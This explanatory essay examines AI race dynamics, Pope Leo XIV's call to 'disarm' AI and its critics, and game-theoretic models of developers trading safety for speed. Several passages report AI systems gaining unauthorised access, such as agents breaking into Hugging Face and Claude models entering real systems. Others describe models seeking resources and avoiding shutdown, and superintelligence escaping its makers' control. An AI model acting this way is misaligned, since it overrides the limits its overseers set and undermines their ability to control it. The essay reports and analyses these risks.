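# Whether AI development can be taken out of competitive and power-seeking dynamics

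## What it means to free AI from competition and domination

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and by extension the companies that build them. At the end of 2026, most of these companies are American, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the lead, and most of the others are Chinese. Each has reason to speed up or cut safeguards for fear that a rival will get ahead, which researchers call race dynamics. Governments add to this pressure because many officials expect AI to determine which country is richer and which army is stronger.

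Many people want to free AI development from competition among developers and from domination, the pursuit of power over other people. In 2026, Pope Leo XIV called for the world to "disarm" AI, and some of the leading companies pledged to slow down. Scholars have drafted plans for treaties and for a single shared project. These proposals often address competition and domination together, but a plan can reduce one and leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

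### What the developers compete for

Companies compete for revenue, and that revenue has grown very fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. By 31 October it was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

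Much of the money goes into the computing power used to train and run the models. Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, and it expects to incur about half by the end of 2030. The total is roughly eleven times its yearly revenue at the October rate. A company with such obligations will find it hard to stop growing, whatever its founders think about safety. The companies also bid against one another for researchers who can train these models.

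States want military advantage. In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance" (Peace Policy, 2026). States also want prestige. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them studies how prestige drove the American and Soviet space programmes, which may have a parallel in the rivalry between the United States and China.

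The United States and China may not be running the same race. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But China does not so far appear intent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

### Competition without domination, and domination without competition

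During 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue. It gained customers but no power over OpenAI, which tripled its own revenue within a year. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle describes the contest between the leading firms as ordinary oligopolistic rivalry, a fight for market share among a few large sellers. Coyle thinks it comes close to a zero-sum game, in which one side gains only what the other loses, and warns against applying that picture to states. The picture looks too strong even for the firms, because the two companies' combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in about eight months, so both could gain at once.

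Domination can exist without competition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites a hypothetical scenario in which one state holds a monopoly on the strongest AI and uses automated surveillance to make a totalitarian regime unshakable at home. No rivals remain, but the people who live there are worse off than they would be under any race. This matters in practice for anyone who wants to end the competition, because a victory for one side would also end it.

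People run the two together because of a particular belief about where the technology leads, which Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. Its argument goes by steps:

- AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, so that progress no longer waits for human experts.
- The developer with the best systems then improves fastest, and a small lead widens instead of closing.
- The leader turns its systems to weapons, to cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and to missile defence.
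- It can now neutralise its opponents' defences at little cost to itself.

The end point of this argument is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. Anyone who accepts every step of the argument must conclude that coming second means being dominated, and that a commercial race is therefore the same thing as a struggle for power.

Rendall and colleagues see early signs of the first step in the role AI coding agents already play in AI engineering. The last step is much less certain. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and others who think espionage would soon erase any lead. Amadori and colleagues describe a rival school, the replacement doctrine, whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without letting any one actor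 overpower the rest. If they are right, the race is mostly commercial, and business regulation may be enough to manage it.

### Power-seeking actors and power-seeking systems

"Power-seeking" is also ambiguous, because it can describe either the people and institutions developing AI or the AI itself. A power-seeking actor is a company, state or person that develops AI to gain control over others. A power-seeking system is an AI system that acts to gain resources or influence beyond what its task requires. A dictator with a perfectly obedient model is a power-seeking actor without a power-seeking system. Conversely, a company that doesn't seek control over anyone may have a model that starts to acquire access and computing power nobody granted it.

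The usual explanation for why a system would do that, which Rendall and colleagues set out, is that it is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. This requires neither malice nor consciousness. They note that the explanation closely resembles neorealism, a theory of international relations in which states seek power because it helps them survive, whatever else they may want.

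The evidence for such behaviour has grown. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. They can cite more recent evidence that systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward: in 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. That incident shows that systems will overstep their bounds to do well on a task, but whether much stronger systems would seek control over people remains an open question.

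The two dangers call for different remedies. A treaty that restrains governments may do nothing about how a model behaves, and training that makes a model more obedient can also make it more useful to a tyrant. The dominance doctrine assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will keep control of it. The people whom Amadori and colleagues group under the extinction doctrine deny this and expect the winner to lose control along with everyone else. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive advantage could turn international anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, into a hierarchy with itself at the top. If the AI system escapes control, it might take that place instead.

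The dangers also reinforce each other. Rendall and colleagues argue that leaders will probably demand AI that serves their own interests, and that those who do not put power first will tend to lose influence to those who do. So the actors most interested in power may well build the strongest systems, and build them in a hurry.

### The dispute over the term "arms race"

Journalists and politicians commonly call competition over AI an arms race, but many scholars object to the term. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile, and that its largest benefits to a country may lie outside the military.

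Scharre then applied Michael Wallace's 1979 test for an arms race, which required two or more states of roughly comparable strength, with closely interdependent foreign and defence policies, whose military spending grew abnormally fast at the same time. The growth had to result from their rivalry rather than from domestic politics. Normal growth was 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation; in an arms race it exceeded 10 per cent and could reach 20 or 25. The United States and China arguably met the conditions on strength and interdependence, but not the one on spending. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. In a later interview, which Rodriguez summarised, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and called the contest an "adoption competition", which the military that best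 learns to use the technology will win.

Those figures are out of date. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics in fiscal year 2027. A year earlier it had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Funding for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion. That appears to be the largest one-year rise for any American defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The Pentagon's whole request was 42 per cent above the current budget, which is beyond the top of Wallace's scale.

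The $53.6 billion drone budget doesn't yet show that Scharre's test now gives the opposite answer, partly because it is a request rather than approved spending. *Defense, 2027*, a summary from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, says the Senate's defence bill provides $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. In October Hegseth was still asking for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation, a special budget procedure (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). The request is also for drones, not specifically for AI. In Oliverio's breakdown, $4.5 billion would go to "collaborative autonomy", and most of the rest would buy unmanned systems, defences against them, and logistics.

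The American figures alone also cannot show that China is spending in response. The general who presented the request pointed to the drone war in Ukraine as a reason for it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) emphasises this difference between reciprocal competition and two militaries that happen to modernise at the same time. It also notes that arms races do not reliably cause war, but still concludes that arms-race dynamics will probably intensify. Scharre's argument from spending is weaker than it was in 2021, but his argument from the nature of the technology is as strong as before.

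The term "arms race" does fit in a narrower sense. Hatz found that scholars mostly agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, but allow that it could include one in military applications. Scharre describes an "arms race in speed". A military that lets machines decide reacts faster, so its opponent must automate too, and each round leaves less time for human judgement. Neither side ends up with a lasting lead or full control of its own forces. High-frequency trading has already produced something similar in "flash crashes", price collapses that happen faster than people can react. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically, but states have no regulator above them to impose something similar. Scharre prefers to call their situation a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to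 respond in kind.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats the arms-race story as a political tool that holds back regulation at home and reduces international efforts to toothless statements of principle. It cites Senator Ted Cruz, who urged the United States to outrace China and not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Coyle argues that the arms-race metaphor harms every country except the United States and China, because it makes AI policy seem a matter of choosing a side. Even if these criticisms are right, dropping the metaphor would not slow anyone down, because the contracts for chips and the drone programmes would remain.

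### Three strengths of the proposal

To "free AI from competition" can mean ending the rivalry, limiting it by rules, or shielding certain uses or stages of development from it.

The most ambitious version is to end the rivalry. Either one shared project does the dangerous work, or all sides agree that nobody will do it. This would remove the cause of race dynamics, but a shared project would have no competitor to restrain it, so it carries the greatest danger of domination. After the Second World War, the United States proposed something similar for nuclear technology, the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it, according to an interpretation Hatz reports, as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

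Limits let developers keep competing, but within bounds that apply to all of them. These might be compulsory safety tests, a ceiling on compute, or pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work and oversight can keep up. Stock exchange circuit breakers are limits of this kind, since traders compete as hard as ever between halts. Such limits need verification, meaning a way for each party to check that the others comply, and they don't reduce the desire for power.

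Shielding is the least demanding version. Rivals stop competing over particular uses of AI, such as nuclear launch decisions or mass surveillance, or over a particular stage of development, such as the final steps towards superintelligence. When the shielded use is a means of controlling people, this version limits domination directly without restricting commerce. Several countries have already given assurances about human control of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a commitment, and suspect that weaker states that are losing ground would be tempted to automate.

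All three versions face the same three objections, with different force. The economic objection is that holding back gives up growth and useful inventions, and that companies with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments cannot afford it. The political objection is that governments that have told their voters they are in a race will not pass the necessary rules, especially against the wishes of the firms they count on to win it. The third objection comes from realism, the school of international relations which holds that states must put their own security and power first. Realists argue that a state that holds back puts itself at the mercy of one that does not.

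## The papal call to "disarm" AI and its critics

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, a public letter on artificial intelligence the length of a short book. Encyclicals are among the most authoritative forms of Catholic teaching, but Leo addressed this one to everyone, not only to the 1.4 billion Catholics. He had signed it on 15 May to mark the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII wrote about the condition of factory workers. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he told the launch audience that AI needs to be "disarmed", a strong word he had chosen deliberately, and compared the task to the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament.

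### The argument, from ownership to disarmament

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV starts from the claim that technology is never neutral, because it takes on the character of the people who design, finance, regulate and use it. For example, the designers of a system that screens job applicants decide what it measures, ignores and optimises, and those decisions favour some applicants before any employer switches it on. Moral scrutiny therefore has to cover how AI is designed as well as how people use it.

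Governments once directed most innovation, Leo writes, but private companies now do, many of them transnational and with more resources than many states. They control the platforms, data and computing power, so they set the terms of access for everyone else. AI also tends to amplify its owners' existing advantages in money, expertise or data. Leo also criticizes governments, describing in chapter five a clash between powers that want to keep their supremacy and others that want to seize it.

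Companies and governments are racing for stronger algorithms and larger datasets to gain geopolitical or commercial dominance. Leo calls this "armed" competition and holds that it is military, economic and cognitive at once. He doesn't define "cognitive", but he probably means competition over what people know and believe, since he warns in a nearby passage that small groups can steer information, consumption and democratic politics.

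If owners and their aims shape the technology, rules about its use are not enough, and in paragraph 110 Leo calls mere regulation "insufficient". He defines disarming AI as taking it out of the contest for dominance and discrediting the idea that technical power confers a right to govern. It also means ending monopolistic control and opening AI to public debate and to the variety of human cultures. It does not mean giving up the technology. He applies the same reasoning to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, arguing that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide what counts as moral.

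It is hard to end monopoly and competition at the same time, because the usual remedy for a monopoly is more competitors, and each new one is another developer with a reason to hurry. Releasing the strongest models for anyone to run would weaken the largest companies, but it would also help armies and secret police. Leo avoids this problem for data by proposing that communities manage it as a common good, but he doesn't extend the idea to chips or trained models. Handing AI to governments would not be enough either, because on Leo's premise a model that belongs to a state takes on the character of that state. A change of owner would help only if the purpose changed too.

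The nuclear comparison is also imperfect. A state can dismantle its warheads and keep its power stations, but a general AI model that can write a bank's software can also plan a cyberattack, and no inspector could remove only the dangerous abilities.

The most serious gap in Leo's argument is that he traces the race to ambition rather than to fear of rivals. A developer's change of heart won't help if its rivals' motives stay the same.

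### Olah on the pressures inside the laboratories

Christopher Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and leads a team that studies the inner workings of AI models, admitted at the launch that every frontier lab, including his own, operates under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing (Olah, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). Labs have to stay commercially viable and at the research frontier, and they face geopolitical pressure and what he called the "older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". He believes that many people in the labs sincerely mean well, and that the incentives will still influence them.

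Olah's account explains the race better than Leo's because it applies even if nobody involved wants power. It is also an admission against his company's interest. Anthropic's computing contracts give some idea of how strong the commercial pressure has become.

Olah asked for criticism from informed outsiders who would tell the labs when they fail, "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". He did not mention laws, limits on capabilities or agreements among companies. But a lab that listens to its critics still has to stay viable and at the frontier, so by his own reasoning criticism will change little unless it also changes the incentives, for example by persuading customers or legislators.

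Some Catholics disliked seeing him there at all. Ned Desmond, in First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, thinks the Vatican gave the industry moral cover, and he pictures "high fives all around" in Silicon Valley. The Next Web's *Pope Leo’s first encyclical reads as tech regulation as much as theology* raises a milder worry, that giving Anthropic the platform placed the encyclical on one side of an existing policy debate, because the company had argued publicly for external oversight of frontier models for two years.

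In *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* (2026), ChinaTalk's chips analyst, a Catholic, rejects the suggestion that the Church had partnered with Anthropic and points to passages in Leo's text that criticise firms like it. Leo's complaint about a morality set by a few people does apply directly to a company that chooses its own model's values. The analyst concludes that Anthropic should seek the views of civil society and religious authorities on those values, however much this slows the work.

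### What Leo asks for and what he leaves open

Leo scatters his demands over several chapters. The ones that bear on competition and power come to this:

| Who should act | What Leo asks for | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Each state | Strong laws, independent oversight, regulation of data ownership, readiness to slow adoption | Which systems the laws cover, who picks the overseers, what the penalties are |
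| States together | A shared framework to curb the technological arms race, rules for cyberspace, reform of the United Nations | Who must join, how members check on one another, what to do if a great power refuses |
| Companies | Clear responsibility at every stage, open debate about the ethics they give their models | Whether any company must split up, shrink or share its models |
| Developers and researchers | Transparency, responsibility towards the communities they affect, awareness of where their work may lead | When to refuse a project |

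The pope is most specific about weapons, where he wants people to keep control of lethal force and to be able to reconstruct how each decision was made. On labour and inequality he favours unions, taxation and social protection, again without much detail. The analyst at ChinaTalk adds some practical steps. Companies could trace their supply chains to avoid depending on inhumane labour for minerals or content moderation, and consult local communities before building data centres.

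In paragraph 106, Leo defends "a slower pace in adopting AI", but slower adoption would not necessarily slow development. A hospital or ministry can take its time over a new system while the laboratory that sold it trains the next one. In the following paragraph he calls more broadly for politics that can slow things down when everything is accelerating, but he does not specify a threshold for doing so. Although his goal is to end the rivalry, his demands would mostly limit it by law or keep certain uses out of it.

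### Words without enforcement

Leo made his case "with words and words alone", according to Public Books' *How I Learned to Fear AI* (2026), and many critics consider this the letter's main weakness. In Il Foglio's *Leo XIV’s morality without politics versus President Trump’s politics without morality* (2026), an essayist finds nothing in the passages on building peace that could compel a reluctant actor. The passages offer only attitudes, spiritual practices, impact assessments and responsible planning, which the essayist considers ineffective tools for extremely ambitious goals.

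The essayist also uses Leo's favourite image against him. Leo contrasts the Tower of Babel, which people built out of pride and to a single plan, with the walls of Jerusalem, which Nehemiah rebuilt by giving each family its own section. But in the Bible, Nehemiah was a governor for the Persian Empire. His builders worked with one hand and held weapons in the other, and he later beat some of his own people to enforce order.

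This criticism holds for relations between states but is too sweeping about companies. Leo asks governments for strong laws and independent oversight, and a government can fine a company or shut it down. Between states, he proposes negotiation and a reformed United Nations, but neither can bind a power that withdraws. His examples of moral progress include the abolition of slavery, which required a civil war in the United States.

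The Vatican has relied on voluntary commitments before. In *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, the political scientist Maryann Cusimano Love (2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Salesforce among the signatories of the Rome Call for AI Ethics, an earlier pledge to follow common principles. The Next Web reports that critics faulted the Rome Call for its lack of enforcement. The encyclical formally supersedes the Rome Call but doesn't provide enforcement either.

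Leo has authority over the Church's own institutions. In *We Have to Do It Ourselves*, the editor of the Catholic magazine The Lamp regrets that Leo did not use it to ban or restrict AI in Catholic schools. By Love's count, the Church runs some 230,000 schools and other educational institutions worldwide, so a ban would have had real effects, but hardly any on the race between laboratories. The Jesuit Spadaro (2026) reports in *Magnifica Humanitas* that Leo did set up a commission on AI inside the Vatican the day after he signed the letter. It joins seven Vatican institutions but has no power over any developer.

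The strongest reply to the charge that the letter is mere words is the precedent of *Rerum Novarum*, which also had no enforcement behind it. The ChinaTalk analyst credits it with sparking Christian democracy and Catholic trade unions and with speeding up labour laws in Europe and the United States. The new letter may have a similar influence. An essay for the Social Science Research Council argues that it gives critics of current AI development a good deal of legitimacy. David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* that Leo's demands closely echo established principles of international law, so legislators and diplomats would not have to start from nothing.

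The precedent is encouraging for rules within a country. A government can bind every AI laboratory on its territory by law, just as it can bind every employer there with a labour law, but it cannot bind a foreign laboratory in that way. Time is also shorter than in 1891. Desmond complains that Silicon Valley moves "at light speed", while Leo's preferred method of encounter, listening and discernment is "frozen in amber by comparison".

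### Leo's reply to the charge of naivety

Leo expected critics to call him naive. In chapter five he attacks a "false realism" that treats war as a permanent part of human nature. He argues that people who hold this view stop looking for peace and discuss only when and how to fight. When they call it irresponsible not to prepare for conflict, he replies that the irresponsible thing is to teach people that war is inevitable.

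Leo also criticises idealists, who he says select the facts that suit their worldview, rename the awkward ones, and so construct a reality to fit their convictions. "Debased" realists see that force prevails now and conclude that it always will, which he calls confusing observation with resignation. He recommends a "healthy realism", which means working out what is achievable given interests, fears, constraints and power. Its means include credible institutions, verifiable guarantees, patient negotiation and the protection of civilians.

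This is a good reply to fatalists, but most realists in international relations base their argument on the lack of any authority above states, not on human nature. Someone can agree with Leo that peace is always possible and still ask what happens to the country that disarms first.

Leo addresses this with "verifiable guarantees", since a state that can check on its rival has less to fear from holding back. But he doesn't explain what the parties would verify or how. He praises the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021 with the support of over seventy countries, but concedes that it may remain largely symbolic because the major nuclear powers have not agreed to it. An AI treaty without the United States and China would have the same weakness. The charge that Leo ignores power is wrong, but he doesn't say how to deal with a powerful state that refuses to take part.

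Il Foglio's essayist similarly concludes that Leo's realism always stops one step short of coercion. The editor of The Lamp finds the passage on realism the most interesting in the letter but doubts that any such realist exists above the level of "a councilman in an ailing medium-sized city".

Love's defence, written for the Arms Control Association, is more confident. She argues that peace is not utopian because most of the world is at peace most of the time. Supporters of deterrence would claim part of the credit for that, so the observation can't settle the dispute. She also goes further than Leo by counting the nuclear ban treaty among the successes of peaceful methods. Her better point is that the Church, unlike the frontier companies, has no AI to sell and can speak frankly about it, which is what Olah said the labs needed. Love advises the Holy See's mission to the United Nations,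 so she knows its thinking well but is not very independent of it.

*In an age of 'false realism,' Pope Leo presses for strategic restraint*, an article in the foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft, interprets healthy realism to mean that leaders should not use a capability merely because they have it and that institutions should slow escalation. This may be the most defensible form of Leo's position. Victims of a cyberattack often don't know who was behind it, and a government that waits to find out avoids striking the wrong country, whether or not its rivals are as patient. But this kind of restraint concerns how states use AI in a crisis, and it gives a laboratory no reason to train its next model more slowly.

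*Between Babel and Power Politics* (Reho, 2026) treats healthy realism as an unfinished agenda and tries to complete it. Reho, who works for the think tank of Europe's main Christian Democratic party, takes from the Congress of Vienna the lesson that order requires both a balance of power and a shared idea of legitimacy. Reho adds that a balance has moral value because it obliges each state to recognise that others exist and have rights, and on this basis supports a common European defence. This restores a role for force, which works against disarmament. If Europeans applied the same reasoning to AI, they would want their own frontier models, which would add another competitor to the AI race.

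### China and the United States

Leo never names China. Decode39's *Is China the elephant in the room of Pope’s AI doctrine?* argues that his warnings about surveillance and profiling fit Chinese practice more precisely than they fit Western technology companies, but that his remedies do not fit China as well. Transparency, independent oversight and the right to contest an automated decision depend on courts and regulators that can act against the government. These remedies are much harder to apply where the state has designed its system without such institutions.

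Leo believes the main problem is that private power has outgrown the state, and he wants politics to regain control. This diagnosis fits the United States fairly well, but it applies less to a country where the state already has control and uses AI to keep it. The Chinese government could adopt strict rules for companies, claim to have done much of what he asks, and keep the same power over its citizens.

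Leo says little about the rivalry itself. The ChinaTalk analyst expected him to explain why no geopolitical reasoning can override humanitarian goals, but found only one paragraph on it. The analyst suggests that the Church wants to stay out of disputes between nations, or that it considers acting rightly more important than the consequences of the race. The second explanation would make Leo consistent, but it won't persuade an official in Washington or Beijing who cares only about the consequences.

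The American government is no more receptive. In LPE Project's *American Reflections on Magnifica Humanitas*, a commentator on the law and political economy of technology contrasts the encyclical with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which describes "a race to achieve global dominance", language close to Leo's own description of the problem. The commentator agrees with Leo but doubts that a message like his can still get through on media platforms that reward provocation. Unlike China, whose institutions make the framework hard to apply, the United States has institutions that could apply it, but its government has the opposite aim.

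### The silence on superintelligence

Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) criticizes Leo for discussing neither artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, nor the catastrophes that leading scientists fear from it. The article likens much of the letter, with its concern for biased algorithms, water consumption and control over data, to an AI ethics paper from 2022. The Vatican had already covered both general intelligence and catastrophic risk in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two of its offices issued in January 2025.

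Leo's view of the technology may explain the omission. He holds that AI systems imitate certain functions of human intelligence without understanding what they produce. The commentator Dean Ball calls this "a punt of the highest order", because such systems already make new contributions to mathematics and science. Many philosophers would agree with Leo that a system has no inner life, but it doesn't need one to outperform people or escape their control.

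Benjamin Jensen, a defence scholar at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, considers the silence a strength. In CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, he argues that American politicians have spent years on a hypothetical rogue superintelligence, which he calls science fiction, while neglecting harms people suffer now. Jensen thinks Leo correctly identifies the immediate threat as a "culture of power" that leaves individuals helpless against automated decisions.

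Jensen is right that those harms are real and do not require superintelligence. But the label "science fiction" has become harder to defend. On 30 July 2026, two months after the launch, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month. Jensen's recommendations also do not address the race. He wants federal grants for testing AI in high-stakes areas, better tracing of minerals and new investment in institutions that fight misinformation. He presents mineral tracing partly as a way to counter the Chinese Communist Party, which uses the encyclical to support the rivalry that Leo wants to end.

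The omission weakens the case for disarming AI more than Jensen acknowledges. Adherents of the dominance doctrine think that coming second in the race to superintelligence is intolerable. Leo could have replied that the lead would not last, that the winner would probably lose control of the system, or that an agreement could protect the loser, but he makes none of these arguments. His principle that technical power confers no right to govern would also apply to the winner of such a race, but the losers would have no way to enforce it.

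## How a race leads developers to accept more risk

Developers may take dangerous risks even if none of them wants to dominate anyone. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can explain why. It is also relevant to a question Leo left open, whether someone who fears a rival can safely hold back.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster. If that level is 0.7, the winner's AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

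A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and that one team considers cutting its safety slightly. The cut improves its chance of beating its rivals, which matters more the more it dislikes them. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss balance, at a safety level of

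μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is the enmity, and each team's ability lies somewhere between 0 and μ. When μ is large, ability mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little. This balance is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

When μ is 1, two teams that are bitter enemies each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. If there are only two teams and their enmity is halved, both choose complete safety.

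The more surprising result is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

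Teams that know only their own ability take more risk if they are weak, because they are unlikely to win otherwise. When everyone's ability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, so a leader with a narrow lead takes large risks. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams were effectively ignorant of their own ability, because nobody knew how hard AI was. Companies now compare their models on public benchmarks, which brings them closer to the case where everyone's ability is public.

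The results have exceptions. If teams know only their own ability and μ is large, extra teams reduce the danger, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. At a μ of 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when both μ and enmity are low.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and encouraging teams to merge. The finding about knowledge concerns how capable rivals are, so it doesn't count against inspecting their safety precautions, which teams in the model cannot observe. A real inspector might learn about both, and would then have to keep each team's progress secret from its rivals.

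The model's results depend heavily on the assumptions that each added unit of safety slows a team by the same amount, that only the first AI matters, and that no team can propose that they all stop. The most important assumption is that a team at full enmity considers a disaster no worse than losing. Most people would consider human extinction much worse than a rival's success, and later models that allow for this give more hopeful results.

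### How much trust restraint requires

A simpler game shows when a developer should hold back. Two developers each choose whether to hold back or race. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | a = 4 | b = 0 |
| Developer races | c = 3 | d = 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back then brings 4p on average, and racing brings 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Holding back is better when p is more than one half. In general, provided that a exceeds c and d exceeds b, holding back is better when

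p > (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b))

This is a trust dilemma. Both developers prefer mutual restraint, but each will race if it doubts the other enough. A developer loses a − c by racing against a rival that holds back, and d − b by holding back against a rival that races.

If c rises to 5, racing against a restrained rival has the highest payoff. Racing then brings 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always 1 more than the 4p from holding back. The formula no longer applies because a no longer exceeds c. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers race and get 1 each, although each would get 4 if both held back. More trust would not help, but a penalty of 2 for racing against a restrained rival would bring c back to 3 and restore the trust dilemma.

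Even in a trust dilemma, the trust required can be very high. If c is again 3 but b is −9, because a developer that holds back alone will be subjugated, it must be 91 per cent sure that its rival will hold back too. Realists warn against holding back first because of this danger.

### Superintelligence as a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They take two assumptions from the case for racing made by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and others: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions should fear the race, though they don't defend the assumptions themselves.

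They see war as the earliest danger. A nuclear power that is behind in the race and expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack the leader's data centres or chip factories before the leader finishes. It may not need to attack if it can steal the leader's work, but then the leader loses its lead. The leader could avoid both attack and theft only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it could keep a huge project secret, or if its rivals still expected to win. But if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, the leader would have no reason to race, and if they expected to win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

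Even if a state avoids war, it may lose control of the system. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in ability, because slow improvement would give rivals time to catch up. A sudden leap also leaves little time to develop methods of control, and a system that can defeat every army could also defeat its makers.

Even a state that keeps control of a superintelligence may lose its political system. The few people in charge of the superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign armies. That would make a coup much easier, so an American victory in the race might destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

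From these dangers Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, after correcting the order of two entries in their table, a state's payoff is 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They infer that a treaty could work even if the checks on compliance were far from perfect.

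Another example in the same paper is much less reassuring. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about survival would build. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. The example leaves out war and the threat to democracy, both of which would make building less attractive. Still, the required confidence ranges from 11 to 90 per cent depending on the numbers assumed, and nobody knows which numbers are right.

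The argument also depends on leaders regarding all three dangers as losses, so that a exceeds c. But a power-seeking leader may welcome unchecked control at home. If that leader also thinks the risks of war and loss of control are small, racing alone becomes that leader's best outcome and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

### How likely a disaster has to be

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rule for telling a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma. A developer that builds superintelligence alone either wins or causes a disaster, and if nobody builds it, nothing changes. Building alone is worse than mutual restraint when the chance of disaster exceeds W / (W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad a disaster is. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, any chance above 10 per cent makes the race a trust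 dilemma. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

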